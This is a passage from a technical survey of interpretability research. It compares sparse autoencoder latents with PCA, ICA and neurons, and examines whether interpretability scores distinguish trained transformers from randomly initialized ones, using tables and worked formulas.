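$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar c_{i,j} - c_{i,j})\, f_j ,$$

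where $c_{i,j}$ is the latent's activation on the original sentence, $f_j$ is its direction, and $F$ is the set of latents they chose to patch. The model finished the computation from there. They measured success with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched model's predictions and its predictions on the target sentence, which is zero if the two are identical. To choose $F$, they used an existing algorithm for finding circuits, which ordered the latents by how much patching each one reduced the divergence over 50 examples. They ran the algorithm separately on the principal components.

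In layer 11 of 24, patching latents reached a given divergence with fewer patches and smaller changes to the residual stream than patching principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which suggests that sparsity caused it.

Latents did worse than principal components when the full set was patched. Patching every principal component turns the original vector into the target vector, so the divergence falls to zero. Patching every latent leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error from the original sentence in place, so some divergence always remains. Sparser dictionaries reconstructed less accurately and left more divergence after every latent was patched.

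Cunningham and colleagues did not include ICA in this test, although it had the highest readability scores of their baselines. PCA is a weak baseline here, because the directions along which activations vary most need not be the ones that encode a name.

### Reconstruction with the same number of coefficients

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports another comparison with PCA, on reconstruction instead of interpretability. Each method had 64 coefficients per token, not counting the first principal component. Fixed PCA always used the next 64 components, while adaptive PCA picked the 64 with the largest squared values on each token. The table gives the share of variance left unexplained for four of the nine models:

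| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | TopK autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

Across all nine models, adaptive PCA left 1.5 to 2.6 times as much variance unexplained as the autoencoder did. Some of the autoencoder's advantage is expected because a wide dictionary has more directions than PCA from which to choose 64.

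Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more interpretable latents. Shi and colleagues describe the gated autoencoder, which reconstructs activations better than its predecessor, but blinded human raters found its latents about as interpretable as the predecessor's.

### Heavy tails as a sign of readability

ICA's strength as a baseline comes from its search for directions whose activity is far from normally distributed. One way to measure this is excess kurtosis. For a direction whose activation on token $i$ is $z_i$, with mean $\bar z$ over $n$ tokens, it is

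$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2\right)^2} - 3 .$$

A normal distribution has $\kappa = 0$. A heavy-tailed variable, which is usually near its mean but occasionally far from it, has a large positive $\kappa$. For example, a feature that is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 otherwise has $\kappa \approx 95$.

If a direction responds equally to ten such features, all independent, it has $\kappa \approx 9.5$, because the excess kurtosis of a sum of $m$ independent variables with the same distribution is $1/m$ times that of one variable. With a thousand features, $\kappa$ would be about 0.1, and the distribution would be almost indistinguishable from a normal one. A random direction in a layer with many sparse features overlaps slightly with most of them, so its distribution should be nearly normal, while a direction that isolates one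 feature should have much higher kurtosis. Related work on sparse dictionaries makes the same connection by recasting the search for a dictionary as a search for directions that maximize a fourth-power norm.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether heavier tails go with better scores. Across their residual-stream dictionaries of all sizes, they correlated each latent's interpretability score with the shape of its activations:

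| Property of the latent's activations | Correlation with interpretability score |
|---|---|
| Mean | −0.09 |
| Variance | 0.02 |
| Skew | 0.20 |
| Kurtosis | 0.15 |

The paper's text gives slightly different correlations, 0.19 for skew and 0.24 for kurtosis. Skew measures how lopsided a distribution is, so it is also high for a unit that is usually near zero and sometimes strongly positive. Either way the relation is weak, since a correlation of 0.2 explains only 4% of the variance in scores. Variance, which PCA relies on, was almost unrelated to the scores.

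Cunningham and colleagues say the result explains why ICA was the best baseline. That is plausible, but the correlations test it poorly because they cover only latents. Latents are trained to be sparse, so most probably have heavy tails already, and the differences among them may be too small to show how much tails matter.

Liu and Han made the wider comparison in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They projected a million activations per layer onto random directions, the decoder directions of published autoencoders, and the components found by ICA. In every model, random directions had an excess kurtosis near zero, the autoencoders' directions had clearly more, and ICA's had the most. ICA looks for non-normal directions, so its high kurtosis only shows that the fitting worked. The autoencoders' result is more informative because they were not trained to maximize kurtosis.

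### Why the 2023 ICA baseline may have been weak

If activations are linear mixtures of statistically independent features, ICA can provably recover those features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that the classical method also assumes exactly as many features as dimensions. Real features may break both assumptions. For instance, features for French text and for French place names are unlikely to be independent. However, the limit on the number of features doesn't explain why ICA did worse in 2023 than dictionaries with even fewer directions.

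Liu and Han blame the software and the fitting. Cunningham and colleagues used a standard implementation that runs on CPUs. Because it converged slowly, they gave it only about 4 million residual-stream activations, compared with 5 to 50 million for their autoencoders. But Liu and Han fitted their components on only 1 million activations per layer, so a shortage of data is probably not the main problem. They point to a few tokens with extremely large activations, which distort the fit, and to a few components that keep oscillating instead of converging.

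The algorithm they use, FastICA, first centers the activations and rescales them so that every direction has the same variance and no two axes are correlated. After this step, directions differ only in the shape of their distributions, and the algorithm searches for the rotation whose axes are furthest from normal. At every iteration it measures how much each component still moves, and it stops when all of them have settled. Liu and Han made three changes:

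1. They divide each activation vector by its length before fitting, so that a few very long vectors can't dominate.
2. If some components haven't settled when the iterations run out, they accept the layer anyway as long as 95% have. They keep the remaining components but mark them as unstable.
3. If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again, stopping at 16.

The first two changes had these effects on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, counting the layers whose fit they could accept:

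| Rule for accepting a layer | Original activations | Activations divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| Every component has settled | 2 | 8 |
| At least 95% have settled | 6 | 10 |

Liu and Han report a 400% improvement, from 2 accepted layers to 10. Some of it comes from a looser rule for accepting layers, but dividing each activation vector by its length was enough to raise the number from 2 to 8. The drawback is that the components no longer carry any information about that length.

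Liu and Han make a convincing case that ICA fails on language models when used carelessly. It is less clear whether ICA failed in the 2023 comparison, because they didn't refit it on Pythia-70M or rescore it with the same protocol. A better fit might have let ICA match the latents beyond layer 4, but this is untested.

### How much context a component needs

A heavy-tailed component could just be detecting individual words. To check, Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each component depends on, which they call its effective receptive field.

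They start with the token on which the component has its largest score, positive or negative, and collect all other tokens where the score has the same sign and is more than half as large. This usually gives about 20 examples. For each example, they run the model on the target token alone, then on the last two tokens, and so on up to 11, stopping when the component is again among the 15 strongest for that token, with the same sign. The receptive field is the average number of tokens this takes, and examples that still fail at 11 tokens count as 11.

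A GPT-2 component for the word "after" needs only one token (a receptive field of 1). One for references to a spokesperson needs 5.3 tokens on average, and one in Gemma for repeated identifiers with rising numbers needs 9.2. Early layers consist mostly of components that need one or a few tokens. Components that need the most context tend to be most common in the middle layers, but every layer has a mixture.

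Components with heavier tails needed less context. The rank correlation between excess kurtosis and receptive field was between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Liu and Han think this partly explains why heavy-tailed units are easier to describe, because the top examples for these units already contain the word or phrase that triggers them. It also makes readability weaker evidence, since part of the link between heavy tails and high scores may come from detectors for single words.

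### Human labels for independent components

Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each model, excluding unstable ones but including components of the word embeddings, and had experts label them. Each component has a positive and a negative side, which can respond to different things, and the experts labeled the side with the strongest score.

An annotator first looked at the receptive field to judge how much context to read, then at the top examples. In unclear cases, the annotator also read examples with middling, near-zero and opposite scores. The annotator then proposed a label and wrote sentences that should activate the component, along with similar ones that should not. If a component seemed to depend on context, the annotator removed earlier text bit by bit to see when the response disappeared. The annotator revised the label until it passed these tests.

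The annotators' confidence in their labels was as follows:

| Model | High | Medium | Low | No clear label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 150 components, 142 got a label, 127 of them with high confidence. For example, a GPT-2 component labeled as video-game language scored 21.5 on a token in "Don't fight before dragon unless our jungler has Smite up", but only 0.2 in a sentence of the same form about not leaving before dinner unless everyone has arrived.

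A second expert then audited the 127 high-confidence labels using new pairs of sentences and rated how well each label held up, from 0 to 10. The expert considered 121 labels supported and six partly supported, and rated 112 at 8 or higher. This auditor had seen the original labels, so the audit was not an independent second opinion. It was also fairly lenient, since the label "Scientific research, Citation" received a 9 even though the auditor renamed the component "scientific reference-title final period", a much narrower pattern.

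These numbers are high, but they can't be compared with those for latents in other studies. Jermyn had to rate whatever interpretation he formed from the examples, while these annotators could revise a label until it worked. They also labeled no latents, principal components or random directions, so we can't tell how many of these would have earned a confident label after the same effort.

The labels give better evidence about heavy tails than the correlations from 2023. Ten of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, and of these, one got a high-confidence label, three got low-confidence labels and six got none. Among the other 140, 126 got a high-confidence label. So ICA components with close to normal distributions are rarely interpretable, although the annotators also couldn't interpret one with a kurtosis of 75.

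The annotators classified 65 of the components, over 40% of the sample, as responding mainly to a particular word or to a surface form such as an initial letter. The others responded to phrases, sentence patterns, topics, positions in the document or longer-range repetition, which suggests that ICA finds much more than word detectors.

### Probing and ablation

Liu and Han compared ICA with autoencoders directly using two tests from SAEBench. The first, sparse probing, measures how much information about a category is concentrated in a few units. For example, the AG News collection contains articles labeled by topic, such as world news. The test averages each unit's activation over an article, selects the $k$ units whose averages best separate world news from the other topics, and trains a linear classifier on only those units. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new articles. Since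 ICA and PCA components can take negative values, Liu and Han counted the positive and negative sides of each component as separate units.

The test covered eight datasets and two layers per model. ICA was competitive with published autoencoders in all three models and consistently beat PCA, so directions chosen because activations along them are non-normally distributed were more useful than directions chosen for their variance. ICA also beat ITDA, a method that builds a dictionary with much less training than an autoencoder. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, ICA outperformed smaller versions of an autoencoder whose latents are ordered so that the first few hundred or thousand form a usable dictionary alone. ICA's competitive results were therefore not due to the published autoencoders being larger.

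The second test, targeted probe perturbation, sets the units most associated with a category to zero and measures how this affects classifiers for every category. A good set of units lowers the score of the intended classifier and does not affect the others. In this test, Liu and Han compared ICA only with published autoencoders. ICA did better when they removed a small or medium number of units, and autoencoders matched or outperformed it when they removed more.

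Dictionary size probably accounts for much of this pattern. If a large dictionary divides world news among dozens of narrow latents, removing five of them has little effect, while five broad independent components may cover most of the topic. With more removals, the autoencoder still has thousands of other latents, but ICA starts to run out of components and damage other categories. ICA's advantage at small numbers of removals is useful for changing a model with a few edits, but it doesn't show that ICA's directions match the model's features better.

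The reliability of targeted probe perturbation is also in doubt. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked SAEBench's measures for noise between repeated runs, agreement with the truth on synthetic autoencoders, and ability to distinguish autoencoders at different stages of training. Targeted probe perturbation failed several of these checks at its standard settings, and Chanin recommends not using it to evaluate autoencoders. Liu and Han acknowledge the problem and ask readers to weigh the result together with their other evidence. The probing result is therefore the stronger of the two, though Chanin also found the remaining measures noisier than researchers generally assume.

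Neither test measures interpretability. *SAEBench* (2025) includes an automated interpretability score with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but Liu and Han did not report it for their components. They show that people can label independent components and that these components are about as useful as latents for classifying text. The only direct comparisons of interpretability are still the 2023 results, in which ICA scored lower than the latents in most layers.

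### Directions that ICA and autoencoders share

If ICA and autoencoders found the same directions, that would suggest both had found something real in the model. Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the most similar decoder direction in a published autoencoder, and most matches were moderately similar. Among the 50 audited GPT-2 components, cosine similarity ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, with a median of 0.44.

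A random direction in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space would have a similarity of roughly 0.15 to its closest match among 30,000 other random directions. The component at 0.10 therefore has no counterpart among the latents, while the one at 0.44 is far more similar to a latent than chance would produce. For the least similar component in each model, the closest latent was inactive on the text where the component scored highest. Two of these three components also had low-confidence labels, so some of what ICA finds and autoencoders miss may not be useful.

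Latents also tended to fire on a single token or a short stretch of a sentence, while components stayed active for longer. For example, a GPT-2 component for financial contexts became active at "bank" and stayed active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Latents are probably better for finding where the model registers a specific phrase, and components are better for following a topic through a sentence.

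ICA only rotates the rescaled activations, so it can find at most 768 components per layer in GPT-2 Small, one for each dimension, and layers that needed a refit have fewer. Liu and Han suggest overcomplete versions of ICA as a next step. They present the current method as a low-compute way to take a first look at a model, complementing autoencoders.

Because each component has two sides that could hold different features, 768 components could yield up to 1,536 readable units. The annotators labeled only the stronger side of each component, so it isn't known how often both sides are readable.

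## Dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights

The comparisons so far cover directions in trained models, where latents are usually the easiest to describe. Some of this interpretability may come from patterns in the text itself, and a network with random weights still preserves many of these patterns. To find out how much of the interpretability depends on training, researchers have also trained autoencoders on untrained transformers.

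### Random weights as a control

The reasoning comes from work on image classifiers, where a saliency map highlights the pixels that matter most for a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones and recomputed the maps. A map that explains what the classifier learned should then look very different. But some popular methods produced nearly the same maps, so their output depended mostly on the picture, even though it had looked like a sensible explanation.

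A transformer with random weights serves as a control for autoencoders. It passes text through the same kinds of layers as a trained transformer, but training has not influenced what they compute. If an autoencoder finds equally readable latents in the random network, readability alone can't show that latents reflect what a model has learned. If the random network's latents are less readable, that would show that training adds something readable, but not that each readable latent matches a feature.

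A freshly initialized transformer differs from a trained one in the size of its weights as well as their arrangement, and weight size affects how much each layer adds to the residual stream. Researchers can keep the size the same by shuffling the trained weights, or by drawing new ones with the same mean and variance.

### Shuffled weights in the one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer and trained an autoencoder on the result. The shuffled network has the same weight values as the trained one, so any difference between the two dictionaries must come from how training arranged those values.

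Bricken and colleagues found that some latents in the shuffled network fired on a single word, but they could not interpret any that responded to more than one. Single-word latents are expected because the network looks up the same vector for every occurrence of a word such as "file" and sends it through the same matrices. Attention adds information from the earlier tokens, but the activations for different occurrences still have a lot in common, and one latent can pick out what they share.

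This is evidence that training matters, but it is an impression from inspecting one very small model, not a blinded rating like Jermyn's. An automated score might have led to a different conclusion, since it is high for single-word latents.

### Chess and Othello

Inspecting latents by hand doesn't show what a good dictionary should contain. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, avoided this problem by using transformers that predict moves in chess and Othello. The models' only input is lists of moves, so they need to keep track of where the pieces are to predict legal moves. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Earlier researchers had shown that simple linear classifiers can read the board from such models' activations. This provides a long list of facts that the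 model is known to represent, such as "there is a knight on f3".

The chess and Othello models both have eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer, with expansion factors of 8 and 16. They used two measures to compare the latents with 768 facts about the chess board, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, and 128 facts about the Othello board.

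The first, coverage, treats each latent as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum. For each fact, they took the latent with the highest F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and averaged these best scores over all facts. Suppose a latent is on in 100 positions, 90 of which have a knight on f3, and 150 positions in the data have one. Precision is 0.9, recall is 0.6, and

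$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.6}{0.9 + 0.6} = 0.72 .$$

The second measure, board reconstruction, is how much of the board can be recovered from all the latents together. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues found every latent that indicates a fact about the board with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 new games, they predicted a fact whenever any latent for that fact was on, and computed the F1 score of the predicted board.

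As a baseline, they trained autoencoders on a version of each model with random weights. The table gives the best result for each technique, including linear classifiers trained with the correct answers:

| Technique | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
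| Linear classifiers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The trained models score clearly higher than the random ones. The random models' coverage of 0.11 in chess and 0.27 in Othello is weak evidence about what they represent, because a latent that is always on could get a score of similar size. Its F1 score would be $2p/(1+p)$ for a fact that is true in a share $p$ of positions. A chess position has at most 32 pieces, so the average $p$ over 768 facts is at most 0.04, and the always-on latent would average up to 0.08. An Othello position has about 34 discs on average, and there are 128 facts, so the latent would average up to about 0.4.

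The small reconstruction score in Othello probably comes from single-token latents. Each Othello token names the square where a player has just placed a disc. Karvonen and colleagues took activations from the token just before White's move, which is Black's last move and so gives the position of one black disc. If the latents give nothing else and there are $n$ discs on the board, precision is 1, recall is $1/n$, and the F1 score is $2/(n+1)$. Averaged over a full game, this comes to about 0.085, close to the 0.08 in the table. In chess notation, the move number comes just before White's move. It doesn't give the position of any piece, and the chess score is 0.01.

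The trained models' dictionaries captured the board only partly. A coverage of about 0.5 means that the best latent for a typical fact matched it only moderately well, and linear classifiers recovered more of the board in both games. Karvonen and colleagues also report that many latents in the trained models reflect surface properties such as the presence of certain tokens. Some latents went well beyond tokens, including one that fired when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood.

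### Five versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on ordinary language models. They used the Pythia family, a set of open models by EleutherAI, in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared five versions of the network:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Trained | New random numbers |
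| Re-randomized throughout | New random numbers | New random numbers |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training |
| Control | A new random vector at every token | Trained |

In the two re-randomized versions, Heap and colleagues drew each matrix's new weights from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained matrix. In the first version, they also kept the matrix that turns the last layer's output into next-token scores. Step 0 uses the weights EleutherAI saved before training began.

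The control keeps all the trained weights but replaces a token's usual vector with new random noise each time the token occurs. The word "file" is therefore a different input on every occurrence, and the activations contain no information about the text. Any description of a latent's activating texts should then perform at chance. The control shows how the measures behave in this case, while the three other random versions keep the text and remove only the learning.

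Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream, with 32 active latents per token and an expansion factor of 64. This gives 262,144 latents for Pythia-6.9B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. They trained on 100 million tokens from the open RedPajama text dataset and covered every layer of the smaller models, every second layer of the 1B model and every fourth layer of the largest. They then sampled 100 latents at random from each autoencoder. They used Llama 3.1 70B both to write the descriptions and to judge them by fuzzing and detection, and summarized the judge's answers with AUROC.

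### Interpretability scores for trained and random networks

The trained and randomized networks had similar scores, far above the control's, on both fuzzing and detection and at every model size. Scores tended to fall with depth in the three smaller models, but not in Pythia-1B. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained version did worse in the later layers. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that the latents of larger autoencoders are more specific and therefore easier to classify.

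They also published fuzzing scores for a small random sample of individual latents in Pythia-6.9B, two for each layer and version. The table averages these over the four earlier layers (0, 4, 8 and 12) and the four later ones (16, 20, 24 and 28), so each cell covers eight latents:

| Version | Layers 0–12 | Layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 |
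| Re-randomized throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 |

With eight latents per cell, the standard error is about 0.04, so most of these differences could be noise. The exception is the control, which scores at chance level, as expected. The sample does match the overall pattern in later layers, where random networks if anything scored higher than the trained one. A researcher who picked the network with the higher score there would choose one that can't predict text.

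The main comparison used 100 latents per autoencoder. Individual scores in the small sample have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so an average over 100 latents has a standard error of about 0.01. A difference of 0.03 between two networks would be visible at any one layer. In Gemma, latents scored at least 0.11 higher than the most active neurons, and a gap that large between trained and random networks would have been easy to detect.

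Heap and colleagues found that interpretability scores failed to distinguish random transformers from trained ones across a range of autoencoder settings. The pattern held for Pythia-160M with expansion factors from 16 to 128 and with 16 or 32 active latents, and for two models when they trained the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million. In Pythia-1B, an autoencoder with an expansion factor of 2 and only four active latents per token reconstructed activations much less accurately, but its interpretability scores were similar. Training on only one million tokens did lower the scores, slightly in the earliest layers and sharply in the later ones.

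### What the random networks' latents respond to

Random networks score so well because many of their latents fire on a single token, as the published examples show. One latent in a re-randomized network responds to the ampersand and has a perfect fuzzing score of 1.00. Others respond to "record" (0.97), "vegetables" (0.96) and the dollar sign (0.94).

Some descriptions are more abstract than the latents they describe. One latent fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its model-generated description is nouns representing people or entities with authority over something.

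Other latents fire on a few unrelated tokens, and their descriptions list those tokens. One step 0 latent, whose description gives "core, climbing, bot, and filtration" as examples, scored 0.92. Such a latent is polysemantic, but it can still score well on fuzzing because the judge can easily confirm that a marked word is on the list. The score therefore depends partly on how short the list is. This also affects the comparison with neurons, since a neuron with hundreds of triggers can't be described this way.

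A latent can score high even when its description doesn't match its examples. One latent, described as "polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.95, but its five printed examples are all words containing "cou", such as "couple" and the French "parcourez". It may also fire on words like "thanks" in other texts that the judge saw. Either way, the description leaves out a large part of what the latent responds to, and a reader can't tell this from the score.

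Unsurprisingly, a random network contains one-token latents at every depth, because the vector for a token such as "vegetables" stays in the residual stream while the random layers add noise to it. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the largest dictionary has about five latents per token. Heap and colleagues also speculate that text is already sparse in a way that random networks preserve or strengthen.

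### Reconstruction and loss recovered

The usual reconstruction measures didn't clearly separate trained from random networks either. Explained variance and the cosine similarity between original and reconstructed vectors were broadly similar for the trained and randomized versions and often far lower for the control. The control's reconstruction error tended to grow with depth, while the other versions' error shrank. Heap and colleagues explain that normally distributed noise has the least structure of any distribution with a given mean and variance, so an autoencoder has little to compress.

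The two re-randomized versions were closer to the trained model than the step 0 model was, especially for larger models and for the sum of latent activations. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomizing preserves the magnitude of the trained weights, while returning to step 0 does not. If so, a gap between a trained model and its own initialization may partly reflect weight magnitude rather than learned structure.

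One common measure, loss recovered, makes sense only for the trained version. It tests whether the model still predicts text well when a researcher replaces the activations with their reconstructions. In the form that Karvonen and colleagues use, it is

$$\frac{H_* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0} ,$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H_*$ is the loss with the reconstructions and $H_0$ is the loss with the activations set to zero. Suppose a trained model has a loss of 3, which rises to 3.4 with the reconstructions and 11 with zeros. Loss recovered is then $(3.4 - 11)/(3 - 11) = 0.95$.

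A transformer with random weights predicts no better than guessing among 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of about 10.8, so there is no performance for an autoencoder to recover. The loss might be 10.9 normally, 10.85 when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the activations, and 10.8 when zeros replace them. The loss-recovered formula then gives 0.5. If the loss with the reconstructions were 10.7 instead, the formula would give −1. The result is mostly noise because the numerator and denominator are both tiny.

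This also makes the trained model's loss recovered harder to interpret. A high value shows that the reconstruction keeps what the model uses, but there is no random network's value to compare it with.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents of trained and random networks differ in kind even when their scores are equal. Trained networks might have latents for abstract ideas, while random ones would mostly have latents for particular tokens. To measure this, they took the examples that activate a latent most, added up the activation on each vocabulary item $t$, and divided by the total to get a share $p_t$. The entropy of these shares is

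$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

It is zero if all the activation falls on one token and grows as it spreads more evenly over more tokens.

Consider one latent that fires only on "papers". Its single share is 1, so $H = 0$. A second latent responds to death and mourning, with a total activation of 8 on "funeral", 4 on "burial", 2 on "mourning" and 2 on "memorial". The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and

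$$H = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 + \tfrac18 \cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits}.$$

Given a good description of either latent, a judge would find the right tokens nearly every time, so both could have fuzzing scores close to 1. Only the entropy shows that the second latent groups different words by meaning.

In the trained models, entropy increased with depth. In the randomized ones it stayed low at every layer, and in the control it was consistently high. The published sample from Pythia-6.9B has the same pattern. (These values appear to be rescaled, since they all lie below 0.75, so they aren't comparable with the bits in the example.)

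| Version | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomized throughout | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Entropy alone can't identify abstract latents, because latents from the random-weight control have entropy as high as those from the trained model's later layers. The control's latents respond to noise, so they activate on many unrelated tokens. Abstract latents should have both high entropy and a good interpretability score.

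Heap and colleagues therefore plotted entropy against score for individual latents in Pythia-6.9B. The control's latents had high entropy and low scores. In the randomized networks, latents with higher entropy scored worse, so the describing model usually could not find a pattern in latents that responded to many different tokens. Only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and high scores. In the published sample, nine of the 16 trained latents have an entropy above 0.4, and four of those nine have a fuzzing score above 0.8. These include a latent for parts of surnames (0.90) and one for identifying numbers in formal documents (0.96). The highest entropy among the sample's 48 randomized latents is 0.37, and that latent scored 0.66.

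This may also explain why the trained network's average score fell in later layers. Latents that respond to many different tokens are harder to describe, so they lower the average. Another possible reason is the one Cunningham and colleagues gave for the last layers of Pythia-70M, that activating texts alone may not reveal what a latent does.

Entropy is an imperfect measure of learned computation. It is zero for a latent that fires on "the" only in mathematical text, although recognizing mathematical text requires much more than looking up a token. It is higher for a latent that fires on "note", "Note" and "notes" because these are different vocabulary items, although grouping them takes little abstraction. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy doesn't directly measure abstractness.

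### Why the three tests disagree

Two of the three tests found a clear advantage for the trained network, and one did not:

| Study | Network | Activations | How they judged latents | Trained network better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer language model | MLP neurons | Inspection | Yes |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Eight-layer game models | Residual stream | Match with known facts | Yes, by far |
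| Heap and colleagues | Language models with 6 to 32 layers | Residual stream | Automated scores | No |

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, because Pythia-70M is about the same size as the game models and its scores did not distinguish trained from random networks.

Where in the network the dictionary is trained could matter for the one-layer model, since the residual stream carries each token's vector forward directly, while MLP neurons receive it only after a random matrix has multiplied it. But Bricken and colleagues still found single-word latents at the MLP, and Karvonen and colleagues found a large gap in the residual stream.

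The data and the measure remain as possible explanations. In ordinary language, a single token is often already a readable concept, such as "vegetables" or "tasks", while a letter or digit in chess notation means little without the rest of the game. Karvonen and colleagues' measures also count only facts about the board, most of which the network can't get from the current token, whereas an automated score counts any pattern that a language model can describe. A latent for the letter "N" in the random chess model would probably get a very high fuzzing score. None of the three studies varied the data and the measure separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

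The three studies' observations are compatible. In all of them, the latents of random networks seem to detect mainly individual tokens, and the results differ because such latents do well on automated scores but mostly not on the other two methods. Karvonen and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence that autoencoders can recover something a model has learned, because the target facts were fixed in advance and a random network could not capture them without training. The result holds for small models of two board games, and no comparable list of facts exists for a general language model.

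### What the result implies for latents and neurons

Heap and colleagues first released their paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then presented a revised version at ICLR 2026 as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new title places the weakness in the metrics and no longer suggests that an autoencoder finds something worth interpreting in a random network. In the revised abstract, they also narrowed the finding to "many settings" and concluded that high average scores don't by themselves guarantee that an autoencoder has recovered learned features. They call the usual measures useful but insufficient, and recommend that researchers routinely include random networks as baselines and develop measures of abstractness.

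Dictionaries trained on a transformer with random weights can get about the same average interpretability score as dictionaries trained on a trained model. This weakens any argument based on the average score. It doesn't show that the latents of trained models are artifacts, and the entropy results are evidence that those latents aren't all single-token detectors.

This bears less directly on the comparison between latents and neurons, because Heap and colleagues scored only latents. It isn't known how the neurons of a random transformer would score. If its latents beat its neurons by as much as in a trained model, the gap would mostly come from the autoencoder finding token directions, which exist before the transformer is trained. A much smaller gap would support the view that training creates interpretable structure that neurons don't show.

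Testing latents' outputs would probably separate trained from random networks better than fuzzing or detection, which test only inputs. In the one-layer transformer, Claude could often predict from a latent's description which next tokens the latent promotes. In a random network, a latent that fires on "vegetables" should promote an arbitrary set of tokens, so even a perfect description of its inputs would not help predict them.

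## Synthetic, Gaussian and shuffled activations

Autoencoders find readable latents even in transformers with random weights, so the sparse structure they rely on can't come only from training. The text may already have this structure and the random layers may preserve it, or the random layers may create it. This is hard to test in a language model because nobody knows its true features. Researchers have therefore built artificial activations, either from features they chose or from noise with no features.

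### How a linear map preserves sparse structure

Heap and colleagues give a short derivation in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Suppose that an activation vector is

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon ,$$

where the columns of $D$ are feature directions, $z$ is mostly zeros, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

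$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon .$$

Multiplying by $W$ gives a result of the same form, with the columns of $WD$ as the feature directions and $W\Sigma W^{\top}$ as the noise covariance. The vector $z$ is unchanged, so the same features are active with the same strengths.

For example, take three features in two dimensions, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. If only the third is active, with strength 5, then $x = (3, 4)$. The matrix with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ maps $x$ to $(10, 4)$, which is 5 times the third feature's new direction, $(2, 0.8)$.

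The new directions may still be harder for an autoencoder to learn. In the example, the cosine similarity between the first and third directions rises from 0.6 to 0.93, so the two features become hard to tell apart. Large random matrices usually change angles much less.

The derivation helps explain the single-token latents in random transformers. Before the first layer, every activation is one column of the embedding matrix, so $z$ has only one nonzero entry. Pythia-6.9B has about 12 vocabulary items for every residual-stream dimension, so there are far more token directions than dimensions even if the embeddings are random. Attention adds a weighted mixture of earlier tokens' vectors, which makes $z$ less sparse but keeps the activation a combination of token directions. An autoencoder can therefore find more token latents than dimensions in an untrained network.

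A linear map can't create sparse structure from Gaussian noise, because $Wx$ is Gaussian whenever $x$ is. If a random network creates such structure, it must come from the nonlinear parts.

### Random MLPs

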